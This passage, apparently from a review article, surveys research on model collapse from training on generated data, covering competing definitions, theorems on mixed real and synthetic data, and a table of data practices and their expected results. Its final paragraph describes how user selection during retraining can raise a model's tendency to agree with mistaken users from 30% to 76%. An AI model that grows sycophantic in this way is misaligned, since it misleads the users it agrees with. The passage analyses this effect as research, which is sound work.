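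This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the image experiments tested settings outside it. A diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 (50,000 small pictures) stayed stable even with equal amounts of real and generated data. On 70,000 photographs of faces, training was stable when λ was below 0.5 but could diverge at λ = 1. Training on generated images alone diverged in every case.

### Eight definitions of collapse

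Part of the disagreement is over what "collapse" means. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) identifies eight definitions in 28 papers. Some define collapse as a rise in error on real data, but they differ on whether any rise counts or whether it must be catastrophic or unlimited. Others define it as losing variety, missing rare events, merging categories or inventing content. One counts it as collapse if additional data improve a model less than they used to.

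Researchers can read the same graph as evidence for or against collapse. In a 2023 experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, an image model's error doubled by the fifth round of training on accumulating data and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the graph as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

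Shumailov and colleagues' theorem has a similar ambiguity. It states that the variance goes to zero and that the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the distance grows because the fitted mean drifts, not because the variance shrinks. This growth is in the average over runs, and it comes from rare runs with huge variances. In almost every run, the mean eventually settles because its steps shrink along with the variance. If the variance estimate divides by n instead of n − 1, the expected squared drift of the mean never exceeds σ².

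Schaeffer and colleagues also show that, in the version with distinct outcomes, the expected number of rounds before only one outcome remains grows in proportion to the sample size. With roughly a quadrillion tokens of public text, they estimate that developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. Rare events can disappear much sooner, because a phrase that should appear once in a data set has a 37% chance of being absent from the next one, however large the data set is. Schaeffer and colleagues forecast that average error won't grow without limit under realistic conditions, but that some rare material will be lost, though they don't know how much.

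### When 1% of generated data does harm

*Strong Model Collapse*, by Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), seems to contradict the reassuring results. It reports that even 1% of synthetic data can be enough for collapse, by which it means that larger training sets stop improving the model. The theory concerns a single round of linear regression in which a share p of the examples follows a slightly wrong rule. As the training set grows, the usual error from limited data disappears, but an extra error remains:

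extra error ≈ p² × mismatch

The mismatch is the error that a model would have after unlimited training on the wrong rule alone. If a fraction p of the training data follows the wrong rule, the fitted rule moves a fraction p of the way towards it, and the extra error is p² times the mismatch. At p = 50% the extra error is a quarter of the mismatch, and at 1% it is one ten-thousandth. This sets a minimum error but does not make the model steadily worse, and a developer would notice it only once the other errors had become equally small.

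Both theorems can be true, because Dohmatob and colleagues hold the quality of the synthetic data fixed as the training set grows. In the regression by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, larger batches also make the models that generate the data more accurate, so the mismatch shrinks.

Experiments support the narrower claim that generated data can make a model worse without a runaway feedback loop. In *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues found that language models performed worse as the synthetic share of their pre-training data rose. Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 2B on mixtures of real and generated answers. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding about 1,024 generated ones helped. With more real examples, adding generated ones almost always hurt, and training on only real data could give better results than training on a mixture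 with ten times as many real examples.

### Fresh data in an unlabelled mixture

Most of these loops contain no new human data after the first round, whereas people keep writing. Developers also can't reliably tell which new pages a model wrote. Turgeman and Tirer (2026) combine both conditions in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, published in November. They return to the normal distribution, keep all the old data, and add a batch in each round that mixes real and generated samples without labels. They prove that the fit converges to the true distribution exactly when this sum is infinite:

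sum over rounds of (real share of the new batch) × (new batch's share of all data)

Any constant share of real data above zero is enough for convergence. With batches of equal size, the second factor shrinks like 1/t, so the share can even fall towards zero if it falls slowly enough. A share that falls like 1/log t still gives convergence, but one that falls like 1/√t doesn't.

However, convergence can be very slow. If less than half of each batch is generated, the estimate of the mean improves as fast as it would with real data alone, apart from a constant factor. Above half, it improves more slowly. When 90% of each batch is generated, halving the squared error takes about 32 times as much data, compared with twice as much with real data alone. So detecting and removing generated text would still be worthwhile, even where the theorem rules out collapse.

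Turgeman and Tirer's theorem covers even a first model that is fitted to a single example and so has no variance. Fresh real data still lead that loop to the right distribution. This result conflicts with a common description of collapse as permanent. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), for example, describes recovery as nearly impossible.

Another 2026 paper, *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, examines networks of models that learn from one another. A model that trains only on another model's output needn't collapse if that other model has stable sources, because collapse depends on whether instability can reach a model through the network.

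### Which data practices are risky?

| Practice | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Train each model only on the previous model's output | Collapse, sooner with small samples or low temperatures |
| Add generated data to the old data and train on everything | Error usually stays bounded, but rare features may disappear |
| Do the same, but train on a fixed-size sample of the pool | Higher error, which usually levels off |
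| Keep adding unlabelled web data, some of it human | Convergence in the simple model, slow if most new data are generated |
| Dilute plentiful real data with unfiltered generated data | No runaway decline, but a worse model |
| Supplement scarce real data with a little generated data | Possibly a better model |

The third row comes from Kazdan and colleagues, who tested this case because computing budgets may not grow as fast as the web. The result held in five settings, including language models.

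Training on web text resembles the middle rows much more than the first. Developers don't discard existing web text after training each model, and Meta's training sets grew from 1.4 trillion tokens for Llama 1 to 15 trillion for Llama 3. The first row describes a developer who repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its own answers and keeps no other data. Developers can easily avoid this by saving the original data.

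Most of these theorems leave out the selection by developers and users of what goes back into training. Filtering can bring in information from outside the loop, for instance when a program checks generated code. But *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) cites a finding that selection by a reward model can turn retraining into an implicit form of preference optimization. Suppose that users always publish the answer they like better of two, that when only one agrees with a mistaken user they prefer it 55% of the time, and that each new model perfectly imitates the published answers. Even without RLHF, a model that agrees 30% of the time would have successors that agree 32% of the time after one round and 76% after twenty.
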